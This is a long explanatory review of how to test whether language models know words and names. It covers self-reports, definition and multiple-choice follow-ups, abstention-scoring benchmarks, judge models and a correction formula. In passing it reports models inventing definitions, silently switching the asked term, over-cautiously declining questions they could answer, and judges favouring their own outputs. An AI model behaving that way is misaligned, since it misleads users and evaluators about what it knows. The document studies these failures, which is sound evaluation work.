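|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pieces or similar words | Yes, especially for compounds and near copies | No | Chen and colleagues tested choices of meaning, not claims to know a word |
| Familiarity without facts | Yes, if an unknown item seems familiar | Yes, if a known item seems unfamiliar | Ferrando and colleagues changed the signal and measured the effect on yes/no self-reports about names |
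| Scoring that rewards answers | Only if training also discourages "no" | No | None on self-reports |
| General leaning towards yes | Yes | No | Only on other kinds of question |
| General leaning towards no | No | Yes | Only on other kinds of question |

Familiarity has the strongest direct evidence, because changing the familiarity signal changed the self-reports, but the effect was small and the test used names instead of words. An evaluator could easily test for a general leaning on words by asking both "Do you know the word X?" and "Is X a word you don't know?" A model that often gives the same answer to both leans towards that answer.

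## Follow-up questions that make the model show what it knows

To check a yes answer, an evaluator can ask the model to define the word, choose its meaning from a list, use it in a sentence, name it from its definition, or state a fact about the thing it refers to. Singh and colleagues describe a tradition of vocabulary tests in which a person can earn credit for a word by giving a definition, a synonym or an example, or by using it in a sentence. The choice of test matters much more for language models, because a model can pass one test and fail another on the same word.

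| Follow-up | What a pass shows | How a model can pass without knowing the item | How it can fail despite knowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the word | It can state the meaning | It works out the meaning from the word's parts | It gives a real sense that the reference definition omits |
| Choose from options | It prefers the right option to the wrong ones on offer | It guesses, eliminates bad options or uses clues in the question | Two options are defensible |
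| Use it in a sentence | It can fit the word to a context, if a marker checks the fit | It writes a sentence that would suit almost any word | It writes the language badly |
| Name it from its definition | It can retrieve the word | It builds the word from obvious parts | It gives a synonym, or can't retrieve a word it would recognise |
| State a specific fact | It has learned something about the item | It states something true of most items of that kind | It knows other facts but not the one requested |

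### Writing a definition

A correct definition is the most direct evidence that a model can explain a word. *Examining Chat GPT with nonwords and machine psycholinguistic techniques* (Vitevitch, 2025) tested GPT-4o in June 2024 on 52 English words from a dictionary of extinct words, two for each letter of the alphabet. The dictionary includes *upknocking*, the nineteenth-century job of waking people in the morning. Each prompt was just "Define" and the word. Vitevitch left out words whose meaning is easy to guess from their parts, such as *biblioklept*, a book thief.

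GPT-4o defined 36 of the words correctly, answered that it did not recognise 11, and got the other five wrong. Three of the wrong answers came from names or words in other languages. For example, *wangary* once meant soft, flabby meat, but GPT-4o identified it as a South Australian town, which does exist. GPT-4o made up the other two definitions. It defined *flothery* as light and fluffy, when the word meant slovenly but trying to look showy, and *tantrels* as mischievous youngsters, when the word meant idle people.

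GPT-4o may have known more than 36 of the words, because Vitevitch did not ask for a best guess at the 11 it declined to define. Its failure on *wangary* may be partly due to the prompt, which didn't identify the word as English.

Leaving out words like *biblioklept* was sensible. *KoAGE* tested models on some Korean words that first appeared after the models' training data ended, so the data probably didn't include them. The 13 proprietary models (models that companies offer only through their own services) correctly defined 19.5% of these words when the parts made the meaning clear, compared with 1.9% when the parts gave little help. A correct definition therefore doesn't prove that the model had learned the word. The distinction hardly matters to a user who wants an explanation, but ignoring it inflates an estimate of how many words the model has learned.

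### Choosing from options

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but they can greatly overstate what a model knows. *KoAGE* asked models to define 2,504 Korean words that had appeared since 2020 and told them to write "don't know" instead of guessing. On average, the proprietary models correctly defined 34.7% of the words older than their training cutoff and 11.1% of the newer ones.

For about half of the words, the models also took a multiple-choice test. Each question gave a sentence with the word removed, and the model chose the best of four options to fill the gap. The wrong options were another new word formed in the same way, a near-synonym that did not suit the sentence, and an expression that the researchers had rejected while collecting new words.

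The proprietary models chose the right word 85.9% of the time for words they had failed to define. Eight open models did so 70.0% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could define fewer than 1% of the words, chose correctly for 66% of those it could not define.

These models may have known more than their definitions showed, but the scores are weak evidence of that. The proprietary models chose correctly for 96.0% of the words they could define, only about ten points more than for words they could not. At these rates, if a model can define half the words on a list, a correct choice raises the probability that it can define the tested word from 50% to just 53%. A wrong choice is more informative, lowering it to 22%.

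The example sentence probably revealed much of the answer. After seeing an example sentence for each word they had been unable to define, the proprietary models correctly defined 39.8% of the older words and 25.8% of the newer ones. If partly correct definitions also count, the share was about 70% for the words that appeared in both tests. So the models could often work out roughly what a word meant from a single sentence, which is useful but isn't what a follow-up to "Do you know this word?" is meant to measure.

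An evaluator can remove this help by showing the word on its own with four possible meanings. The result still depends on which wrong options are used, because a model can often reject a meaning that doesn't resemble the word.

### Using the word in a sentence

For each of 100 words, Conde and colleagues asked their twelve models to write two Spanish sentences. The first had to contain the word, and the second had to leave it out but relate to the first sentence and complement its meaning. The expert who marked the definitions also judged whether the models had used the words properly.

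The best model, Llama-2-70b, used 25 words correctly, and two models used none correctly. Across all twelve models, 502 of 1,200 definitions were valid, compared with 108 of 1,200 attempts to use a word.

Singh and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They asked models to write three sentences about a given topic that naturally included a rare English word, and separately to define the word. They then repeated both tests on compressed versions of the same models. The table shows some results before and after compression to about 2.6 bits per parameter.

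| Model | Sentences include the word: before | After | Correct definitions: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 91% | 89% | 84% | 48% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 97% | 93% | 72% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60% | 71% | 68% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% | 53% | 87% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 91% | 90% | 87% |

After compression, Granite could no longer define almost half of the rare words it had defined before, but it used the rare words in sentences nearly as often. In the Spanish study, by contrast, models could define far more words than they could use.

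Conde and colleagues' expert accepted a sentence only if it used the word meaningfully, whereas Singh and colleagues' program only checked that the sentence contained the word, which the prompt had already supplied. After compression, Granite no longer recognised *dirge*, a mournful song, but still included the word in every reply. One sentence began "We decided to take a dirge through Europe", which would have failed the Spanish test.

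Singh and colleagues chose this measure to show that a model can still use a word fluently after it has lost the word's meaning. The score can even rise when a model loses knowledge. After compression, Qwen2.5-0.5B included the required word more often, partly because it repeated words mechanically. The losses were mainly in very small models, so these results are weak evidence about the large models that most people use. They do show that an evaluator can't assume a model knows a word because it used the word in a grammatical sentence.

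The Spanish scores have a different weakness, since a model could fail because it wrote poor Spanish. Some models mixed in English, as in "una cola larga y bushy" (a long, bushy tail), or invented half-English, half-Spanish words. From the smallest Llama-2 model to the largest, the number of words defined rose only from 42 to 50, but the number used correctly rose from 3 to 25. The larger models were probably better at writing Spanish and following the instructions, and also knew a few more words.

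A sentence can also be too vague to show that the model knows the word. "We heard a dirge yesterday" is correct, but it would still be correct with "lecture" in place of "dirge". A better prompt asks for a sentence that would let a reader work out what the word means.

### Naming the word or stating a fact

Producing a rare word from its definition is good evidence that a model knows the word, because there are no options to guess from. Failing to produce it is weaker evidence that the model doesn't know the word, since Xia and colleagues found that models could usually pick out a word they had failed to name.

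Here too, a model can work out a word from its parts. In one *KoAGE* task, models received the meaning and parts of an existing Korean word and had to coin a new one. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the existing word in 81% of cases when it could already define that word, and in 61% when it could not. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 74% and 45%. The task was easier than naming a word from its definition alone because the models also had the parts. And since they were supposed to coin a word, a different answer doesn't show that they had forgotten the existing one.

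Asking for a fact is more useful when the term is the name of a person, place or event, because such names often have no dictionary definition. Li and Shi sensibly require that the fact not appear in the question, since otherwise a model could pass by saying that the Battle for Wagner was a battle. The fact should also be untrue of most similar things, because a model could safely guess that almost any festival takes place every year.

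However, a model can know an item well and still fail a very specific question about it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8. A model that doesn't know this may still know that coal coke is a fuel made from coal. An open question with several acceptable answers is a fairer test of whether a model knows the term at all.

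### Defining a concept and applying it

A person who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, so teachers can reasonably treat a good definition as evidence of understanding. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inference is unsafe for language models.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" represents an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). A small set of questions *S* is enough to test people if everyone who agrees with the correct interpretation, *f*\*, on *S* also agrees with it everywhere else. Such a set can exist because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and also write faulty haikus.

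A language model may misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. It could then answer every test question about a concept correctly but get other questions about it wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham Potemkin villages.

They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, it then had to do three things:

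- decide whether something was an example of the concept
- produce an example that met certain conditions
- edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

The models failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. When asked to recognise examples, they got about 28% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. The reported failure rate for this task is 0.55 because it is scaled so that 1 means no better than guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem with a word that rhymed, and then correctly said that its word did not rhyme.

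Some of these failures may reflect a lack of skill rather than a lack of understanding. Many people can explain a sonnet but would struggle to write one. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they support this with examples, not with people's scores on the same tasks. Failure rates also differed between models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing 23% of the production tasks and Qwen2-VL failing 62%.

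Another experiment's results are harder to explain by a lack of skill. Each model generated an intended example or non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether it was an example. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted the intended label about 32% of the time. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 contradicted themselves only about 2% of the time, so even then the problem was not common to all models. But DeepSeek-R1 still failed 52% of the editing tasks despite its consistency.

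Adding an application question to the definition may not solve the problem. When Mancoridis and colleagues required correct answers to several recognition questions as well as a correct definition, they became only modestly better at predicting whether a model would answer ten more questions correctly.

Asking for definitions is enough to count the words a model can define. But someone who wants a model to find examples of the sunk cost fallacy in a report should test whether it can recognize them.

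### Benchmarks that score abstentions

Unlike most tests, the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues, who work at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, scores wrong answers and abstentions differently. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. Models have no web search or other tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. A judge model sorts the replies into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). Three scores follow:

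- accuracy = *c*/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of those it did not get fully right. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so it runs from −100 to 100.

For example, GPT-4o gave 36 correct and 5 incorrect answers about extinct words and did not attempt 11. Its accuracy was 69%, its hallucination rate was 31% and its net score was 60. If it had guessed at the 11 words and got three right, its accuracy would have risen to 75%, but its net score would have fallen to 50.

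When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. GPT-5 was more accurate than Opus (39% compared with 36%), but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Models have improved a lot since then. The newer version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, both the highest of any model. The difference between the two means it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't answer fully correctly, even though it was allowed to decline.

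Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, presumably because it declines most of the questions. The net score has a similar flaw, because a model that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth in the original ranking.

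A wrong answer on this benchmark is like a false yes. The benchmark can't detect the equivalent of a false no, because it doesn't test whether the model could have answered the questions it declined. Of the three scores, accuracy comes closest to measuring how much a model knows, but it will underestimate what an over-cautious model knows.

### A protocol for one term

The following procedure tests whether a model knows the word *lavacaras*. The prompts are examples, and an evaluator should try them on a few words before using them in a large test.

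1. **Decide what counts as correct.** Accept "a person who flatters someone for personal advantage" and its equivalents. Decide in advance what to do with "washbasins", for example by accepting it only if the model says that it is the plural of the Andean word *lavacara*.

2. **Turn off web search and other tools.** In *KoAGE*, search raised the share of new words that three models could define from between 11 and 23% to between 52 and 70%. Leave it on only if the aim is to test what the model can find out.

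3. **Ask the yes/no question in a fresh conversation.** "Do you know the meaning of the Spanish word *lavacaras*? Answer yes or no." Use a new conversation for every later question too, so that the model's earlier answers can't influence it.

4. **Ask for a definition.** "*Lavacaras* may or may not be a Spanish word. If you know what it means in Spanish, define it in one sentence. If not, write 'I don't know'." This names the language and, unlike "What does *lavacaras* mean?", doesn't imply that the word exists.

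5. **Repeat the request for a definition four times.** Count the word as known if, say, at least four of the five definitions are correct. When the KoAGE researchers re-ran four models with a different temperature setting, overall accuracy changed by at most 3.6 percentage points, but the results for individual words agreed only 79 to 88% of the time. One attempt may be enough to estimate a total, but it is a shaky basis for a verdict on a single word.

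6. **If the model says it doesn't know, ask for its best guess.** Record the guess separately. "Flatterer" would suggest that the model knew the word after all, because the parts of *lavacaras* point to washing. With a word like *biblioklept*, a correct guess would prove much less.

7. **Test the meaning on new cases.** Ask whether a Spanish speaker could call Ana a *lavacaras* in each of three situations. In one, she praises all her boss's ideas because she wants a promotion. In another, she tells her boss that a plan won't work. In the last, she washes her children's faces every morning. The right answers are yes, no and no. A model that answers at random will get all three right one time in eight, and a model that always gives the same answer will fail.

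The situations come last because they contain clues to the meaning. For the same reason, correct answers to them should not make up for a wrong definition.

| Definition | New cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | All correct | The model can define the word and apply the definition |
| Correct | Some wrong | The model can define the word but may not use it reliably |
| Wrong | Any result | The model fails the follow-up test, and an earlier yes was a false yes |
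| "I don't know" | Not needed | The model fails the follow-up test, but a correct best guess suggests over-caution |

The full procedure takes at least nine requests for each word that the model defines. For the 91,168 words that Martínez and colleagues took from the RAE dictionary, that would be about 820,000 requests and 456,000 definitions to mark. A test of that size would have to use only one definition per word and limit the repeats and new cases to a sample of the words.

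## Marking the follow-up answers automatically

Conde and colleagues had an expert mark 1,200 definitions by hand, 100 from each of their twelve models, and then tested whether the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT could do the marking instead. They tried two prompts. In the first, they gave ChatGPT a word and a model's definition of it, and asked whether the definition was correct. In the second, they gave it the dictionary's definition and the model's, and asked whether the two were equivalent.

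The table shows how often ChatGPT agreed with the expert. The last column, added for comparison, shows how often a marker that rejected every definition would have agreed.

| Model that wrote the definitions | ChatGPT without the dictionary entry | ChatGPT with the dictionary entry | Rejecting every definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7b | 70% | 86% | 34% |
| SOLAR-10.7b | 72% | 87% | 41% |
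| Mistral-7b | 82% | 86% | 49% |
| Llama-2-70b | 72% | 86% | 50% |
| Llama-2-13b | 73% | 90% | 54% |
| Yi-34b | 62% | 77% | 55% |
| Llama-2-7b | 65% | 81% | 58% |
| FLOR-6.3b | 67% | 67% | 61% |
| Bloomz-7b1 | 77% | 75% | 62% |
| Yi-6b | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Gemma-7b | 56% | 57% | 80% |
| Bertin-6b | 73% | 67% | 81% |

The dictionary entry raised average agreement from 70% to 78%. Agreement rose for nine of the models, stayed the same for FLOR, and fell slightly for Bloomz and Bertin.

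Even with the entry, ChatGPT did worse than rejecting every definition would have done for Gemma and Bertin. It disagreed with the expert about 43 of Gemma's definitions. The expert had accepted only 20, so ChatGPT must have accepted at least 23 that the expert rejected. Using ChatGPT's marks would have raised Gemma's score from 20 words to between 23 and 63.

Some of the disagreement may come from the prompt. The expert accepted definitions that gave only one of a word's senses, but such a definition is not equivalent to a dictionary entry with three. This difference would make ChatGPT too strict, but it was more often too lenient when marking Gemma's answers.

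In early 2024, Conde and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was not accurate enough to mark answers for a whole dictionary. Newer judge models give the same marks as people more often, but they still need a trustworthy reference and a clear marking rule.

### The steps of automatic marking

To mark a model's definition of *lavacaras*, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Collect the definition. Save the whole reply, because a second meaning or a change of mind may come at the end. Hide the name of the model that wrote it, as Singh and colleagues did, so that the name can't influence the verdict.
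2. Fetch a reference definition. Copy every sense in the dictionary entry, then check a sample of the copies. For *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, the researchers scanned a 1966 dictionary and had a language model extract the definitions. Of 100 entries they checked, six had the wrong meaning.
3. Ask a judge model whether the two match. The prompt might be: "A dictionary defines the Spanish word *lavacaras* as 'a person who flatters someone for personal advantage'. Does the answer below give this meaning? Does it add any wrong meaning?"
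4. Record the verdict as correct, partly correct, wrong or declined. *KoAGE* counts "don't know" as wrong, which is fine for totalling the words a model can define. Recording it separately makes it easier to find over-cautious models.
5. Send a random sample to people, who mark the definitions without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include both acceptances and rejections, since a judge can be reliable about one and not the other.

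### Why a judge needs the correct meaning

A judge without a reference has to rely on its own knowledge of what the word means. If it has also learned that *lavacaras* means "washbasin", it will accept ChatGPT's wrong definition and might reject the correct one, "flatterer". This is a risk because language models learn from much of the same text and can make the same guess from the parts of a word. When the judge and the tested model share an error, the marking can't distinguish it from a correct answer.

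*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes an answer that a model wrote from retrieved passages and that human annotators marked as contradicting its source. A judge given only the answer missed the error, but it flagged the answer when it was also given the three passages. The paper also found that, in question answering, feedback from a judge that had the question but lacked the source knowledge made the system perform worse than it had before the feedback.

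*Do Before You Judge* (2025) had the judge answer each question itself and use that answer as the reference. This made the judge much better at spotting wrong answers when its own answer was right, but a judge that was confident in a wrong answer could penalise correct ones. Neither study was about definitions, so they are indirect evidence that a judge might make the same mistakes about words as the model it marks.

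A judge doesn't need a reference if it knows the words well. Singh and colleagues gave two judges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 4 31B, only a rare English word and a definition to mark. A person who had looked up the words in three dictionaries then marked 65 of the definitions and agreed with each judge on 62.

The two judges agreed with each other on 96% of more than 98,000 definitions. They could still have made the same errors, so the human check matters even though it was small. That check provides little evidence of how well the judges mark dialect words, new words or regional senses, which they are less likely to know and for which a reference matters most.

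### When the reference is wrong or incomplete

A judge might not follow the reference answer it receives. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges to mark answers against them. Marking became much less reliable across a broad range of judges because they relied on what they had learned in training instead of the reference. Common changes to the prompt did not solve the problem.

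Ignoring a wrong reference might be sensible in ordinary use, but a judge can't easily distinguish a wrong reference from a correct one that conflicts with its own errors. If it confidently takes *lavacaras* to mean "washbasins", it may disregard the dictionary definition, "flatterer".

Incomplete references cause a different error by making judges too strict. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that when 624 answers were judged against references, 66 verdicts were too strict and five were too lenient. Most of the strict errors occurred where the reference was incomplete. Another 26 answers had been marked wrong because they didn't match the references, although human annotators considered them correct. Judges with only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges with retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

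This suggests trusting matches but checking rejections more closely. The Mainz study seems to suggest the opposite, since the researchers found mistakes in four of the 50 acceptances they checked and in none of the rejections. The two results are compatible because the models got nearly all the dialect words wrong, which left few correct definitions for the judge to reject by mistake. Even if the judge rarely accepted a wrong definition, those mistakes would make up a noticeable share of its acceptances. If a judge accepts 4% of definitions and 8% of those acceptances are mistaken, it has wrongly accepted only about one definition in 300.

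Language models write some of the reference answers. In *KoAGE*, lexicographers defined the words taken from published reports on new vocabulary, but a model defined the words that the researchers collected automatically. The model based its definitions on dated examples of each word in use, which is safer than relying on memory, but an error in a definition could still cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

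### Three ways to mark the same word

Exact matching, text similarity and a judge model can mark the same definition differently. The table shows how two simple automatic methods mark five invented answers about *lavacaras*. The reference is "a person who flatters someone for personal advantage". The keyword method accepts any answer with a form of "flatter". The similarity score is the number of distinct words the answer and the reference share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

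| Answer | Suitable verdict | Keyword method | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| someone who sucks up to the boss | Correct | Rejects | 0.15 |
| a basin for washing one's face | Wrong | Rejects | 0.17 |
| a person who insults someone for personal advantage | Wrong | Rejects | 0.78 |
| a flatterer, or a towel for the face | Partly correct | Accepts | 0.15 |
| washbasins (plural of the Andean word *lavacara*) | Depends on the rule | Rejects | 0 |

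Requiring the exact wording of the reference would reject all five answers. The keyword method avoids the washbasin error but misses a correct paraphrase. The similarity score is worse, because it ranks the insult highest and the washbasin above the correct answer. A judge with the reference can recognise that someone who sucks up to the boss is a flatterer. The judge still needs instructions about the towel and the Andean word, because the reference doesn't settle how to mark them.

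The results of a keyword method depend heavily on its list of accepted answers. Singh and colleagues began with one synonym per word and required an exact match. By this measure, uncompressed models could define only 19 to 46% of the words. They then marked the same definitions less strictly. Accepting other forms of the synonym, such as "exhaustion" for "exhausted", raised the range to 27 to 56%. Allowing about seven synonyms or phrases per word, such as "soothe", "ease" and "relieve" for *allay*, raised it to 62 to 94%.

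Even with the longest list, the matcher was stricter than the judges. It gave lower scores than gpt-oss-20b in 247 of 257 tests, and its scores were ten percentage points lower on average across all the tests. Its errors also depended on which models it was marking. For eight small models before compression, gpt-oss-20b accepted 64% of the definitions the matcher rejected. After severe compression, it accepted only 26%, because more of the definitions were wrong. The share of the matcher's acceptances that gpt-oss-20b also accepted fell from 95% to 79%.

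The matcher was still accurate enough for the study's main purpose, measuring how much each model lost through compression. Its estimates of the loss differed from the judge's by an average of 2.5 points. Its estimates of the total number of words a model knew would have been much further off.

More advanced similarity methods compare numerical representations of texts, so they can match synonyms. But they can also give a high score to a wrong answer on the right subject, such as an invented biography of a computer scientist that resembles a real one. Li and Shi measured how similar models' replies about people and other named things were to reference texts. Excluding refusals, replies with a correct specific fact averaged 0.88 and those without one averaged 0.80. The two groups overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them.

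Ide, Nohejl and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Lexicography*, compared similarity scores and judge models on definitions for Japanese learners' dictionaries. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two markers rank all the definitions in the same order and −1 if their orders are opposite. For overall quality, GPT-5.5 had an average tau of 0.67 with three human markers, compared with the markers' average of 0.58 with each other. The best similarity method had a tau of 0.33.

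The choice of judge mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.56 overall, but only 0.26 on whether the definitions covered all the senses in the reference. GPT-5.5 scored 0.54 on that same criterion.

### Giving credit for facts about names

Names need a different marking rule because a model could state many facts about a person or event, and a short reference contains only some of them. In Li and Shi's NameRank test, the judge saw the name, the description in the question, a reference text and the model's reply. To earn credit, the reply needed a specific, correct fact that was hard to guess and that the question had not revealed. The fact also had to be true of the right person or thing, not just of someone with the same name. General praise or an obvious guess about the person's field earned nothing. One qualifying fact was enough, so a long reply had no advantage over a short one.

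The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could reject a claim using anything it knew. It could credit a fact missing from the reference only if it could verify the fact from its own knowledge. This avoids penalising a model for knowing something the reference leaves out, but it also means the judge's own mistakes can affect the marking. For obscure people such as contest medallists, Li and Shi therefore let the judge credit only facts in the reference or major, widely documented achievements.

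To test the rule, Li and Shi ran fictional names through the whole process. The judge gave credit to about 1% of the models' replies about fictional people and products. The rate was higher for fictional papers, at 6%, because a descriptive title lets a model guess what a paper is about. These are good results, but fictional names can reveal only undeserved credit, not how often the judge denies credit for a true fact.

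A comparison of three judges suggests that the choice of judge matters. On the same 538 replies, Gemini gave credit to 57%, Claude Opus 4.6 to 58% and GPT-5.1 to 42%. The gap between Gemini and GPT-5.1 varied considerably between groups, although Li and Shi describe GPT-5.1's strictness as fairly uniform. For computer science professors, Gemini gave credit to 58% of the replies and GPT-5.1 to 28%. For people credited on a report on GPT-5, the figures were 7% and zero. All three judges ranked the groups in the same order, so the choice of judge matters less for comparing groups than for estimating how many names a model knows.

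### How closely judges agree with people

The percentage of verdicts on which a judge and a person agree can be misleading. If 96% of the definitions in a test are wrong, a judge that rejects everything will agree with a perfect human marker 96% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

where *p* is the share of verdicts on which the two agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. The judge that rejects everything has a kappa of zero, because *p* and *c* are both 0.96.

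In *KoAGE*, a judge and a Korean-language expert each marked 150 definitions as fully correct, partly correct or wrong. They agreed on 81.3%. The reported kappa of 0.72 implies that chance would have produced agreement on about a third:

κ = (0.813 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333) = 0.72

The judge and the expert therefore achieved 72% of the possible improvement over chance.

Evaluators who test a judge only on clear-cut examples will overestimate how well it works in use. When the *KoAGE* team tested candidate judges on approved definitions and deliberately wrong ones, the judges were right 96 to 97% of the time. On real answers, the chosen judge agreed with the expert 89% of the time about whether a definition was fully correct.

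Agreement on all three verdicts was higher when the tested models had seen only the word (91%, kappa 0.85) than when they had also seen it in a sentence (72%, kappa 0.57). Perhaps agreement was lower because the sentence led to more definitions that were roughly right. When two judges marked the same 300 answers from Claude Sonnet 5, they agreed on about 80%, and most of their disagreements were over whether an answer was partly or fully correct.

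Jung and Gonen used a different test for PhantomBench, where the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided only whether a reply was an abstention. Four people marked 120 replies. The test left out each person in turn and checked whether the judge matched the other three about as well as that person did. The judge passed against all four, though the test allows a margin in the judge's favour because a judge is cheaper than a person. This is good evidence that the judge could recognise abstentions, but the test didn't cover whether it could recognise a correct definition.

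| Answers marked | What the judge decided | Human check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish definitions, with dictionary entry | Equivalent or not | One expert, 1,200 definitions | 57 to 90% agreement, depending on the model |
| Mainz dialect definitions | Same as any listed sense or not | 100 verdicts | 50 of 50 rejections and 46 of 50 acceptances right |
| New Korean words | Correct, partly correct or wrong | One expert, 150 definitions | 81% agreement, kappa 0.72 |
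| Rare English words, no reference | Correct or wrong | One person, 65 definitions | 95% agreement, kappa 0.83 |
| Replies about invented terms and names | Abstention or not | Four people, 120 replies | Passed against all four |
| Japanese dictionary definitions | Four percentage scores | Three people, 96 words | Tau 0.67, compared with 0.58 between people |

These results can't be used to rank the judges, because the tasks and measures differ. Several also rely on a single human marker, so some of the disagreements may be the marker's mistakes. A judge that made 50 correct rejections may still reject some correct definitions, and its true error rate could be several per cent.

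A judge model may also give its own answers higher marks. In the Mainz study, Llama 3.3 70B was both the judge and one of the models tested. It came first by less than one percentage point, so a slight preference for its own wording could have put it there. *KoAGE* avoided this by using a judge from a different company than the tested model. In a separate task on how new words were formed, the team had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 mark 462 words coined by Claude models. Opus scored them four points higher, a small difference that may not be due to favouritism.

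### Answers that are hard to mark

Many words have several senses, and dictionaries divide them differently. Ide and colleagues give the example of "money", which has one definition in a Cambridge learners' dictionary and several in an Oxford one. A judge that pairs each sense in an answer with one in the reference could reject a good definition because it combines two of them. In the Mainz study, the prompt asked for only one definition, so accepting any sense in the dictionary was reasonable. An answer accepted under that rule shows that a model knows something about a word, but not that it knows all the main meanings.

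An answer may also combine a correct meaning with an invented one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defined the Japanese word for "big" correctly but added that it can describe a person who doesn't worry about small things, which is not one of its meanings. Ide and colleagues suspect that the model confused the word with the one for "wide", which has this meaning in an expression about having a "wide heart".

They give such answers two scores. *Precision* is the share of the answer's meanings that the reference supports, and *recall* is the share of the reference's meanings that the answer covers. "A flatterer, or a towel for the face" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. Conde and colleagues' expert would have rejected it because of the invented meaning, but a rule that accepts any matching sense would pass it. An evaluator who keeps both scores can apply either rule later without marking the answers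 again.

A model may silently replace the term in the question with a similar one. Jung and Gonen describe a model that was given the invented term "deathinducing excitation" and explained the real death-inducing signaling complex. The explanation might be accurate, but it answers a different question, and a user could easily miss the switch. Their scoring does not cover such cases. If the original term is real, a definition of the wrong term usually won't match the reference. An invented term has no reference, so the evaluator should also ask the judge which term the answer explains.

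Not every change of this kind is an error. "Constantflow element" is probably "constant flow element" with a missing space. If the version with the space exists, the test item is wrong and the model has sensibly corrected it.

Refusals can contain false claims too. When Jung and Gonen asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that it was not a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport in 2017. Marking this reply as "declined" would hide the false claim about the collision, while marking it as "wrong" would hide the statement that the crash was not widely known. The reply needs one mark for whether the model declined to explain the term and another for whether its other claims are true. The judge can give the first mark from the reply alone, but somebody has to look up the facts for the second.

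## Correcting a yes/no count from a spot check

Marking 90,000 definitions by hand is impractical, but a person can mark a few hundred. If the evaluator chooses them at random, they are enough to correct the count of yeses for the whole list and to estimate how far off the corrected count might be.

### The correction formula

The correction uses three numbers:

- *Y*, the share of all items to which the model answers yes
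- *p*, the share of the yeses that pass the follow-up test
- *m*, the share of the noes that would pass it

The share of items that the model knows, in the sense that it would pass the follow-up test, is

known share = *Y*·*p* + (1 − *Y*)·*m*

The first term is the share of words that the model answers yes to and can define, and the second is the share that it answers no to but can define. The invented model described earlier answered yes to 75 of 100 words, and it could define 60 of those and five of the other 25. So *Y* is 0.75, *p* is 0.80 and *m* is 0.20, and the known share is 0.60 + 0.05, or 65%.

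A short program can count *Y* exactly, even for a whole dictionary, but the evaluator has to estimate *p* and *m* by marking definitions. To estimate *m*, the evaluator must ask the model to define words it has just said it doesn't know, using the same request and marking rule as for the words it said it knew.

The formula works even if the yes/no question is a bad one, though the estimate is less precise. ChatGPT answered yes for about 80% of the Spanish dictionary when asked if it knew a word's meaning, but for only 40 to 50% when asked if the word was valid. With the same follow-up test, both questions would give the same known share, apart from chance, because the words missing from the lower count would raise *m*. Gemma-7b answered no for every word, so *Y* is zero and the known share is *m*, or 20%.

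### What the ChatGPT check implies

Martínez and colleagues found five wrong meanings in their hand check of 100 words. If ChatGPT had answered yes to all 100, *p* would be 0.95. If we also assume that all its noes were right, *m* is zero and the known share is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.76

That is about 69,000 of the 91,168 words, compared with 73,000 from counting yeses.

However, the 100 words were a random sample of the dictionary, and the team looked for wrong meanings only among the words for which ChatGPT answered yes, probably about 80 of them. This reading fits the team's description better. It implies that 75 of about 80 yes answers passed, so *p* is about 0.94 and the known share is 75%.

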